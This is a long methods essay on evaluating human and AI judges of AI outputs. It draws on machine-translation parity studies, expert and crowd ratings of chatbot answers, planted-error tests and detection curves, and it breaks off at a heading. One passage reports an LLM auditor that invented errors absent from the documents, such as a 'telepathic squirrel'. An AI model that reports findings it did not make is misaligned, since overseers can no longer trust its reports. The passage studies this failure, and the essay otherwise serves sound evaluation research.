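Finally, experts should quote the passage that decided their vote and say what is wrong with it. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this for translations. Professional translators mark each error and grade it as major, minor or neutral. Translations lose five points for most major errors and one point for most minor ones. The neutral grade is for purely subjective opinions and carries no penalty. People evaluating AI outputs could do the same, so that an expert who would have chosen a different tone can note it without counting it as a fault.

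Many studies define "expert" loosely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts its 58 human labelers as experts because they are mostly graduate students. An entrance exam is better evidence of skill. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023) describes a dataset of translation errors whose annotators were trained and then had to score at least 95% on a 100-example exam to be hired. A second professional then labelled a random 10% of the data without seeing the first labels, and agreement between the two sets was 0.97 on the paper's scale. An entrance exam for judging chatbot answers can use pairs with planted errors.

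### A tie between human and machine translation

A well-documented case of experts overturning a tie comes from machine translation. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored single sentences, shown in random order, from 0 to 100, and their scores for the system did not differ significantly from their scores for professional translators.

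Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference. Under that definition, a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach, and raters who can't tell good translations from bad will almost always find it.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the same translations again in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*. They asked professional translators, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, to choose the better translation of each text or call a tie. Four judged accuracy against the Chinese original, and four judged fluency from the English alone. Each translator compared both single sentences and whole news articles. The researchers also included pairs in which one option was mostly shuffled words, and replaced a translator who did badly on them.

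| Question and unit | Prefer machine | Tie | Prefer human | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | No (p = 0.244) |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | Yes (p < 0.001) |

When the professionals judged the accuracy of single sentences, they were as undecided between the human and machine translations as the crowdworkers had been. The same professionals favoured the human translation once they could read whole articles, so in this comparison the sentence-level raters had lacked context rather than expertise. One article described a new app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within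 six sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences has little reason to object.

The result for accuracy in whole articles is weaker than its p-value suggests. It rests on 104 votes for the human translation against 74 for the machine, and the significance test treats them as independent, although two translators judged each article. Agreement between translators (kappa) ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. If two votes on the same article have a correlation of 0.3, the test statistic falls from about 2.25 to 1.97, right at the 5% threshold. The case for a real difference therefore depends partly on the other evidence from the same translations.

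In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) compared expert and non-expert raters. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers without translation training ranked a human translation against machine translations from Microsoft and Google. All five saw the sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences visible. TrueSkill, a rating system like Elo, converted their rankings into scores. Among the professionals, the human translation scored 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant gap. Among the non-experts, the scores were 1.32 and 0.94, and the gap was not significant.

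The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130. However, the comparison includes only one pair of professionals, and one pair of non-experts reached 0.195. Even 0.254 is low, so the two professionals still often disagreed.

Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the original evaluation had been translated from English, and translations tend to be simpler than original writing. On those sentences, Microsoft's system scored slightly higher than the human translation, but not significantly. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored clearly higher. The reported tie may therefore partly reflect real parity on easier sentences, which hid a difference on harder ones.

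In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), one of the researchers, a native speaker of both languages, classified the errors in human and machine translations of 150 sentences without knowing which were which. The human version had at least one error in 81 sentences and the machine version in 118. These error counts don't depend on anyone's overall preference, and they favour the human translation, as did the professionals who read whole articles.

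The choice of human translation also mattered. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues ordered a second one from another agency, which had it edited heavily for fluent English, and the editing dropped parts of the meaning. Professionals judging whole articles found the first human translation more accurate than the second by 64% to 27%. The second translation beat the machine's on accuracy by only 50% to 41%, which was not a significant difference. A machine rated equal to "human quality" may therefore have matched only a mediocre human translation.

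### What translation researchers changed

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks competing systems, adopted some of these lessons in 2019. It used only texts first written in the source language and let raters see the surrounding document. An English–Czech system that had outscored human translation under the previous year's rules now scored significantly lower. However, the raters were still not professional translators. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowdworkers provided about two thirds of that year's judgements and machine-translation researchers the rest.

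Freitag and colleagues then had six professional translators for each language pair mark every error in the leading translations from WMT 2020. The translators saw whole documents, and three of them marked each passage. In the official Chinese–English results, a human translation had come last of the nine entries with a WMT score. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation.

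The official WMT evaluation differed from the re-annotation in more than the choice of raters, since its crowdworkers compared each output with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. In the same study, crowdworkers and professionals also scored the Chinese–English entries by the same method, on a scale from 0 to 6 with the document visible. The crowdworkers ranked the two human translations second and seventh, and their ten averages all lay between 4.83 and 5.11. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second. Since the method was the same, the raters' skill probably explains the difference.

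Freitag and colleagues also argue that marking errors separates close systems better than scores do. They point to two systems that differ by 0.04 on the 0–6 scale but by much more in error points. However, the units aren't comparable. The gap is about 29% of the spread across the eight machine systems on the scale and 35% in error points, so marking errors separates the two only slightly better. The main benefit of marking errors is that each verdict comes with a reason others can check.

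Professionals also differ in strictness. On Chinese–English, the strictest of the six gave 79% more error points than the most lenient. If one expert had scored one system and another expert the other, this could have made equal systems look different or hidden a real difference. The same experts should therefore judge both responses in a pair.

By 2022, error marking by professional translators who could see the whole document had become the gold standard for WMT's tests of automatic metrics, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). Two or three professionals judged each passage.

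### Experts and crowdworkers on chatbot answers

Chatbot evaluation has less evidence of this kind, and it is harder to interpret. The broadest comparison comes from MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

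Nearly the same figures could arise without any difference between experts and crowdworkers, so they don't prove that experts see what crowdworkers miss. Two experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. With that much variation, two duos that each agree internally will often contradict each other by chance. Suppose that on every pair each rater, expert or not, votes for one response with probability 0.65, for the other with probability 0.16 and for a tie with probability 0.19. Two raters then disagree 52% of the time. Among pairs on which both duos agree internally, the duos give different labels 23% of the time and name opposite winners 9% of the time.

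Real pairs vary, and if some have obvious winners, chance would produce fewer contradictions than this. Another of Jha's results suggests a small real difference between experts and crowdworkers. Three language models used as judges agreed with the crowd's majority label more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on pairs where the model's verdict didn't depend on the order of the responses. If experts and crowdworkers voted alike, the judges should agree equally often with both. But this gap doesn't show which group is right, and under Jha's main method of analysis two of the three intervals touch zero.

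Jha found that experts and crowdworkers did not disagree more often when the two models were closely matched, even though ties on Chatbot Arena are more common between such models. The two groups' labels differed on 48.1% of pairs between the closest models, 50.3% in the middle group and 51.4% between models far apart. These rates include pairs on which two raters in a group disagreed and a tie-breaking rule chose the group's label, which could hide a trend. The share of pairs on which the groups picked opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule Jha applied. When two experts disagree, an evaluator should report that the pair has no expert verdict, or add a third expert.

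Jha compared the judgments of MT-Bench's own authors with those of recruited experts, so neither group consisted of crowdworkers. The two groups differed on 30.5% of 246 pairs and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners at almost the same rate on MultiPref, which fits the idea that any two small groups will contradict each other about this often.

In both datasets, the six models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. An evaluator who only needs to rank a few well-separated models may therefore learn little from hiring experts. But Jha estimates that changing the group would move at least one model in 28% of six-model rankings and in 86% of ten-model rankings. Explaining individual ties is harder, because disagreements that cancel out in an average still affect each pair.

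### Re-checks of Chatbot Arena

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports an early re-annotation of the site's own votes, covering 160 randomly chosen contests between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students judged the contests blind and were told to check facts online, which took three to five minutes per contest. They agreed with the site's voters 72.8% to 83.1% of the time, and with each other on 89.8% of the Llama contests and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 ones. The paper attributes most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and concludes that the votes are of decent quality.

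Raters can often agree by chance when one model usually wins. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the Llama contests among the site's voters and 89.4% according to the first student. If ties were rare, two people who picked it at those rates without reading anything would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more than the observed 72.8%. On the GPT-3.5 contests, the two students would agree about 76% of the time by chance, compared with the 79.4% observed. The paper's examples of disagreement between the students are mostly prompts with no single right answer. Because GPT-4-Turbo was so far ahead, the study contains little evidence about ties between strong models.

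Surge AI, a company that sells human annotation, gives a much harsher account. It says it re-checked 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, which it describes in a heading as "52% Wrong". It doesn't say who judged the votes, whether they worked blind, how it chose the 500 or how it counted ties. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that unpaid volunteers can't be trusted.

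An expert's disagreement with a vote doesn't make the vote wrong. On MultiPref, experts disagree with each other about half of the time, so Surge AI might have found a similar rate of disagreement if it had re-checked experts' votes. Its two examples are more persuasive than its percentage. In one, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The other answer correctly pointed out that the sizes differ, since the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. The examples show that voters sometimes miss checkable errors, but two examples can't show how often.

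The company that runs the site, now called LMArena, has since created a separate ranking, Arena Expert, from the hardest prompts by expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking, using data from December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were nearly tied in the general ranking, at 1460 and 1465, but Opus was clearly ahead on expert prompts, at 1545 to 1440. By the Elo formula, its expected score against Grok rises from about 0.49 to 0.65.

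LMArena attributes the wider gaps to the higher standards of experts. But visitors to the site judge answers to their own prompts, so expert votes differ from general votes in both the voters and the prompts. The two models may answer ordinary questions equally well and differ only on hard ones, in which case the general voters were right to find no difference. LMArena also picked this pair from 139 models to illustrate the contrast, so the contrast is probably more striking than in a typical pair. A fair test would show ordinary voters the expert prompts and the models' answers to them. If they also favoured Opus, the harder prompts would explain the wider gap. If they split evenly while experts favoured Opus on the same answers, expertise would be the better explanation.

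### Lay and expert readers of the same AI writing

Skill and taste are harder to tell apart in fiction, because there is no reference book to show which paragraph is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked language models and writers who had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and had to pick one each time.

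When the models worked from a prompt with instructions and examples, trained and general readers disagreed about quality. The odds ratio for choosing the AI passage was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. Going by the probabilities the paper reports for other conditions, these ratios correspond to choosing the AI passage about 27% and 57% of the time. Trained readers agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.41), whereas general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08). Chakrabarty and colleagues expected the low agreement because tastes in literature differ, but it could also come from guessing. The study did not ask readers to judge the same pair twice.

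The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Both groups now preferred the AI passages, which trained readers chose with a probability of 58% and general readers with a probability of 70%. Software that had flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages as machine-written flagged only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the more strongly the software flagged a passage, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. This effect was much weaker among general readers.

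The experts may have noticed clichés that other readers pass over, which would be skill, or they may have recognised AI writing and marked it down for that reason. They were writers themselves, and their group had written the excerpts that were compared with the AI's, although nobody judged their own. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16.4% of the effect of detectability on their choices. Style can reveal the source of a text even when the source is hidden, so an evaluator should ask experts, after they vote, which model they think wrote each response.

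*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar comparison using majority verdicts. Experts preferred human writing for quality in 82.7% of comparisons, and lay readers did so in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, these figures fell to about 38% and 31%. The experts now chose the AI text in 56 of 90 comparisons, which would rarely happen by guessing, so the result doesn't support the paper's suggestion that fine-tuning makes AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers. Most of the gap between experts and lay readers disappeared, but two groups can agree without finding the texts equal.

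*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds two main groups of readers. One, largely lay readers, gives more weight to readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gives more weight to how a theme develops, expressive style and the emotional course of a story. This looks like a difference in taste, but it could also involve skill, because a reader who has never learned to follow how a theme develops can't give it any weight.

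### When a different vote shows skill

An expert's written reason for a vote, unlike the vote alone, often shows whether the expert is more skilled than the first raters or only has different taste.

| Question about the expert's reason | If the vote shows skill | If the vote shows taste |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone else verify it? | Yes, from the text, a source or a calculation | Only that the feature is present, not that it is a fault |
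| Do other experts, working alone, find the same fault? | Most do, given enough time | They name different features, or share a professional convention |
| What do the original raters do when they see the reason? | Most accept it and change their votes | They say that they had noticed the feature and keep their votes |
| Does the fault matter to the intended reader? | Yes, because it misleads the reader or fails the task | Only to someone who shares the expert's preferences |

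The WeChat example would probably pass all of these tests if anyone ran them. Anyone can count the app's three names without knowing Chinese, and the names would confuse a reader of the article. The cake pan example would probably pass too. A preference for a story with a less predictable ending usually fails the first test, even if every expert shares it. A publisher who wants literary merit may still choose to follow the experts, but one who wants to please general readers has reason to follow their votes.

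Agreement among experts is therefore not sufficient, because people trained in the same profession learn the same conventions and can converge on a preference that outsiders have no reason to share. Disagreement can also hide a skill that all the experts have. For example, the psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers might all have caught a wrong drug dose.

Expertise can also make a rater more tolerant. Freitag and colleagues examined an English–German human translation that linguists had rewritten to move as far as possible from the usual wording. It came last of ten in the official WMT 2020 ranking, but professional translators ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that raters without the translators' skill prefer literal translations because these are easier to compare with the original. Raters of AI answers may likewise mistake unfamiliar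 wording for a fault, and experts would then correct the ratings.

If the experts also vote tie, that is stronger evidence of real parity, but not proof. The professional translators who rechecked their own error lists found many errors they had missed the first time, and two experts with the same training may miss the same error. The strength of this evidence depends on how often these experts catch errors of the relevant kind, which the evaluator can measure by planting such errors in the outputs.

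## Pairs with a planted error

An evaluator can learn how often raters miss errors by planting one in a copy of a good response and having raters compare the two. If most raters don't prefer the original, their ties on other pairs are weak evidence that those pairs are free of similar errors.

### Building the pairs

The evaluator first chooses a kind of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tests LLMs as reviewers of scientific manuscripts, lists each kind with its original and altered wording. One edit changes "a 2.25× speed-up" to "a 2.5× speed-up", which contradicts the manuscript's results. Another replaces "performs comparably to prior methods" with "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Other edits attach a p-value of 0.08 to a claim of statistical significance or reverse a conclusion.

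An attentive reader can catch these errors without outside knowledge because they contradict something else in the manuscript. A panel that catches all of them could still miss a false claim that the Sieve of Eratosthenes finds generators. The evaluator should therefore also plant errors that only someone who knows the subject would notice, and report the two detection rates separately.

Next, two people who know the subject should be shown where the edit is and check that it makes the response worse, because some edits turn out to be harmless or debatable. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted 34 wrong scores among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and then discarded eight, excluding cases in which experts had no clear consensus or could not verify the error from the video itself.

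The edit should leave length and style unchanged, since many raters base their votes on them. An evaluator who removes a necessary step should replace it with a harmless sentence of similar length. The edit also shouldn't leave traces, such as a change of tone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then trained language models to guess whether someone had altered a piece of code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces. An evaluator without the means to train a model can ask a few colleagues to guess which responses contain an edit. If they guess well but can't name the error, they are noticing some other trace of the edit.

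The contractors also wrote an explanation of each bug, as if they had found it in code review. These explanations make the results easier to score. In a study by McAleese and colleagues, people judging written reviews of the code agreed with each other more often on whether a review mentioned a specific known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

Raters who see the damaged copy next to the original can compare the two texts word for word, so they will notice the error more easily than they would in practice. A more realistic method is to damage one response of an ordinary pair. One group of raters compares A with B, and another compares A with the damaged copy of B. Suppose B wins 50 of 100 votes in the first group and the damaged copy wins 30 of 100 in the second. If everyone who notices the error votes against the damaged copy and everyone else votes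 as before, 40% of the second group noticed it. With so few votes, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so the evaluator needs several such pairs for each kind of error. Asking raters to quote any error they find gives a more precise count, but it also makes them look for errors in every later pair, so a separate panel should do this.

For the same reason, planted errors should be rare, and raters should get the same instructions as for ordinary pairs. In the teaching video study, the experts knew that the AI system could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores, and no video had more than three altered scores out of ten.

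### From sizes of error to a detection curve

To find how small an error raters can catch, the evaluator plants the same kind of error in several sizes. For example, an answer about cake pans might give the area of a 9-inch round pan as 70, 85 or 117 square inches, when the true area is about 64. The evaluator then plots the share of raters who catch each error against the size of the error to get a detection curve.

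Errors in text have no natural unit of size, so a simpler task shows the shape of the curve more clearly. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, asked 113 people to choose the longer of two lines on a screen. People could view only one line at a time and were paid according to the length of the line they chose. The longer line always measured 240 pixels. Each person judged each pair five times by forced choice and five times with the option of letting the computer flip a coin. The table gives the results for eight of the 12 pairs. The third column assumes that people either see the difference or guess, so if a share p sees it, the share of correct choices is p + (1 − p)/2.

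| Difference in length | Correct under forced choice | Estimated share who saw the difference | Chose the coin flip when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 49.7% | 0% | 19% |
| 3 pixels | 59.6% | 19% | 16% |
| 5 pixels | 69.2% | 38% | 15% |
| 7 pixels | 74.2% | 48% | 15% |
| 9 pixels | 80.4% | 61% | 14% |
| 15 pixels | 91.0% | 82% | 9% |
| 20 pixels | 96.5% | 93% | 6% |
| 30 pixels | 98.6% | 97% | 2% |

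Detection rises gradually as the difference grows, so the smallest difference that a group reliably catches depends on the standard for "reliably". If the standard is an 80% chance of seeing the difference, the limit is about 15 pixels, or 6% of the line's length. If it is 95%, the limit is between 20 and 30 pixels. The evaluator should choose the standard before looking at the results.

The tie option is a poor substitute for this curve. Between 1 and 9 pixels, the share of people who saw the difference rose from zero to about 61%, but use of the tie option, a coin flip, fell only from 19% to 14%. Duffy and Smith had told people that one line was always longer, which probably discouraged them from choosing the coin flip. They also found that accuracy declined during the session, so evaluators should spread planted errors throughout it.

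Zhao and colleagues used two grades of difference between texts. When one answer left out a necessary step, their human annotators usually chose the more complete one. In the "soft" grade, one response was only somewhat more specific than the other, and both annotators chose the more specific one in just 1 of 100 pairs. The smallest difference these annotators notice must lie somewhere between the two grades. A tie from them is therefore good evidence that neither response left out a necessary step, but almost no evidence that the two are equally specific.

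The soft pairs also show why someone must confirm that an edit does harm before the raters see it. Otherwise, a tie could mean either that the edit did no harm or that the raters missed it.

A more serious error isn't necessarily easier to see. The bugs that contractors inserted for McAleese and colleagues were more severe on average than bugs that raters had already spotted in ChatGPT's answers, yet reviewers found them harder to catch. The evaluator should define a planted error's size by the harm it would do to the reader, not by how many people notice it.

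Detection also depends on who is looking. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, reports a test in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification with three planted errors. All three noticed an ethical problem involving surveillance of users. Only the programmer noticed code that would let an attacker send commands to the database. Nobody explicitly identified a contradiction about whether the system should process data immediately or in batches, though the programmer came close. Three people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the pattern suggests drawing a separate curve for each kind of error and each group of raters.

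Each point on the curve needs enough planted errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If raters catch 9 out of 10 errors of one size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If they catch 45 out of 50, the range narrows to about 79% to 96%.

### Detection and false alarms

A high detection rate doesn't show that a rater has good judgement, since someone who reports an error in every response will catch every planted one. The evaluator also needs to measure the rater's false-alarm rate, using identical pairs or responses without a planted error.

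Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines the two rates. It assumes that every response seems wrong to the rater to some degree. Flawed responses seem more wrong on average than sound ones, but the impressions vary, so the two groups overlap. The rater reports an error when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. A cautious rater has a higher threshold than a suspicious one and so reports fewer errors, both real and imagined.

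The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between a rater's average impressions of flawed and sound responses. It equals z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal distribution. For example, z is 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%. A rater who can't distinguish flawed responses from sound ones reports errors equally often in both, so their d′ is 0.

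The experts in the teaching video study caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. Their d′ is z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.13. A more suspicious rater who caught 60% of errors with 30% false alarms would have a d′ of 0.78. That rater would find more errors than the experts but be worse at telling flawed responses from sound ones.

The same theory predicts that if the experts lowered their threshold until they raised false alarms on 30% of sound items, they would catch about 73% of errors with the same d′ of 1.13. Asking raters to be strict can thus raise the detection rate without making them more perceptive. McAleese and colleagues found a similar trade-off in written code reviews. Reviews that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but they also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs.

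Under forced choice, a rater doesn't need a threshold for calling two responses different. In theory, a rater with a d′ of 1.13 picks the response without the planted error in about 79% of pairs. When an evaluator offers a tie button and sees many ties, the raters may therefore have a high threshold and could have picked the better response if forced to choose.

Some apparent false alarms are correct, because responses without a planted error can still contain other errors. McAleese and colleagues reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". A second rater, working without help, gave a much lower rating to 6% of them. When raters saw an LLM-written critique that pointed out a problem, they substantially lowered their rating in 24% of cases. Someone should check each reported error against the text before counting it as a false alarm.

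This check is essential if an LLM does the rating. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and asked a language model to find them. It found 50% of them in single documents and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. In the large batches it also reported absurd insertions that weren't in any document, such as a "telepathic squirrel". Counting its reports would not have revealed the failure. Parekh and colleagues recommend automatically checking every finding against the source text, which requires the auditor to quote the passage.

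### What the experts in the teaching video study caught

The experts in that study were checking an AI system's scores of teaching videos, not comparing two texts. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI system's score and reasons for each quality and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI system's scores by at least two points, and they counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as catching the error. The table adds d′ for each size of error, using a false-alarm rate of 10% throughout.

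| Gap between the planted and original score | Detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 |
| All planted errors | 44% | 1.13 |

The experts missed 45% of the four-point errors, the largest possible on a five-point scale. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, they did not reliably catch errors of any size on their own. The trend is less certain than the table suggests, because all three rates together come from only 26 planted errors. The overall d′ is better supported. Dong and colleagues also used the full agreement scale and found that a planted error received lower agreement than a correct score 77% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

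The d′ of 1.13 doesn't predict how well raters would compare chatbot answers. The experts had already scored each video themselves and were asked to verify every score, which made their task easier, but they were judging qualities on which experts often disagree, which made it harder.

Suppose that 30% of responses on some subject contain a serious error. If a rater with these experts' overall detection and false-alarm rates reads a response and reports no error, the chance that it contains one falls only to 21%. If the rater instead catches 90% of errors, with the same false-alarm rate, the chance falls to about 5%.

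Adding raters helps less than it would if they judged independently, because people with similar training tend to miss the same errors. If five experts each caught 44% of errors independently, at least one of them would catch 94% of errors, although at least one would also raise a false alarm on 41% of sound items. One video placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of meiosis, although replication happens before the cell starts to divide. The AI system pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A thirteenth expert with the same background would probably have missed the error too.

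### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A detection rate for planted errors applies to real outputs only if the planted errors resemble the ones that strong models make. McAleese and colleagues say that theirs did not, calling the two distributions "quite different". They gave contractors an LLM that reviews code and asked them to insert bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts, so the bugs were subtle by design. Human reviewers with a median of five years' experience in Python, who could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review, caught substantially fewer of these bugs than the LLMs did. The researchers attribute this mainly to how short the human reviews were, then to reviewers' unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

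The comparison set of natural bugs was biased the other way, toward errors that people can catch, because it contained only ChatGPT answers in which a rater had already found a clear fault. Neither set includes the natural errors that raters missed, which matter most for interpreting a tie. A panel may do better or worse on those errors than on planted ones.

Errors that look natural can still differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 LLM-written submissions for students' work and rated the LLM's errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78 on average). But 46.4% of the LLM's errors were faulty conditions, such as a wrong comparison, and 21.9% were faults at the boundaries of a range. The students made a wider variety of errors, and 28.3% of their submissions fitted none of the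 named categories. Evaluators who ask a language model to plant errors, as McAleese and colleagues suggest doing next, may get convincing examples of only a few kinds.

Real answers can also contain several errors at once. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) groups the errors that researchers and subject experts found in LLM answers to scholarly questions into seven categories. Some answers both left out material and stated false facts, and in others the model had confused technical concepts or misunderstood a basic scientific principle. Natural errors may therefore be harder to notice than planted ones. If an evaluator changes one figure in a sound explanation, the rest may contradict it. When a model misunderstands a principle, its mistakes are more likely to be consistent with each other, so the reader has fewer contradictions to notice.

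Natural errors may also be harder to see because the text around them looks authoritative. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators of LLM answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and became more willing over time to accept speculative content as "good enough". The participants were a small, specialised group at one institution, so the result may not hold for other raters. It still suggests planting errors in answers as polished and well referenced as the ones under evaluation, because raters would catch errors in short, plain answers more easily and the measured detection rate would be too high.

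The evaluator can also start from a real error. If experts have found a mistake in a strong model's answer, they can write a corrected version that is otherwise identical. The evaluator can then show the two versions to different groups of raters, with both groups comparing their version to the same rival response. The error is natural, its location is known, and the answer's other mistakes stay in place. This method covers only errors that experts can find, so it can't show how often everyone misses an error.

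### The small-improvement test

Philosophers and economists have used the opposite kind of edit, a slight improvement, to study what a tie means to the person choosing. If two things are exactly equal, slightly improving one should decide the choice. If it doesn't, they were not exactly equal, even though neither was better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". Her term is narrower than real parity, which also includes exact equality. In *Hard Choices*, she explains her test for this relation with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. Suppose neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet. If the original pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved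 pie would have been better than the sorbet. So the original pie and the sorbet weren't equally good, and since neither was better, some other relation must hold between them.

Other writers accept the example but explain it differently. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the example can't distinguish truly incomparable options from cases in which "better than" is too vague to give an answer. The chooser may also be undecided. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that a person's choices can show whether they are indifferent or undecided. Someone who is indifferent between the pie and the sorbet should treat them alike when choosing between either one and a third dessert. Someone who is undecided may not, and offering the pie with cream as the third dessert can reveal this.

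*Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness*, a doctoral dissertation, describes a laboratory version of the test. People could commit to a choice immediately or postpone it. To check that those who postponed weren't merely indifferent about when to commit, the researchers added a small gain for committing immediately. They found significant evidence that some people had no settled preference between the options. In the first experiments on such hard choices, Messerli and Reuter found that a significant majority of people judged them inconsistently, in the way the pie example describes. They concluded that parity or "rough equality" explains their results better than incomparability.

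All of this depends on the chooser perceiving the improvement. Chang therefore advises making an improvement bigger if it falls within the margin of error. Duffy and Smith illustrate the reason with the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's example of a long row of coffee cups, each with one gram more sugar than the last. A person may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefer one end of the row to the other.

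Their line experiment shows how an imperceptible improvement would mislead an evaluator. When one line was 239 pixels long and the other 240, people paid to pick the longer line did so in only 49.7% of trials. Someone who applied the small-improvement test to two 239-pixel lines, without checking whether people could see the added pixel, would wrongly conclude that the original lines were unequal.

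To apply the test to AI outputs, the evaluator takes a tied pair, A and B, and improves A slightly, for example by adding a useful instruction. The evaluator then compares the improved version, A+, first with A and then with B. The table shows three possible results.

| A+ against A | A+ against B | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 50 to 50 | Raters don't perceive the improvement, so the test shows nothing |
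| 90 to 10 | 88 to 12 | The raters regarded A and B as about equal |
| 90 to 10 | 55 to 45 | A and B may be on a par, or the raters may be undecided or have opposing tastes |

Even in the last case, the raters may have had trouble seeing the improvement. The added instruction is easy to spot when comparing A+ with A, because nothing else differs, but it can get lost when comparing A+ with B, which may also differ in length, order and tone. The evaluator should therefore try larger improvements as well. If a somewhat larger one decides the vote, the raters probably missed the small one or gave it little weight. If B still ties with a version of A that nearly everyone recognises as much better than the original, the responses probably have different strengths that raters find hard to weigh against each other, or the panel is divided. Each rater's votes can help distinguish these two cases.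 When tastes are opposed, the same people keep choosing B however much A improves, while undecided raters switch sides or call a tie.

Chang's dessert example rules out ignorance as the cause of the tie by assuming that people have authority over what tastes better to them, but raters have no such authority over whether a tax answer is correct. If B contains a false claim about a deduction that nobody notices, raters who consider A and B equal will prefer A+ to B as readily as they prefer it to A. The test will then show that raters judged the two responses equal, although B was worse.

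## Tasks with a known correct answer

Planted errors show whether raters catch mistakes that an evaluator chose. To measure how often raters miss the mistakes that strong models make on their own, the evaluator can use tasks with known correct answers, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks with tests, questions about a text, and requests for facts. The raters vote without seeing the correct answers, and the evaluator then compares their votes with the answer key. For questions about a text, the evaluator can also hide the passage from the raters, so that they judge the answers as a user judges claims about a document they haven't read.

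### Sorting the pairs

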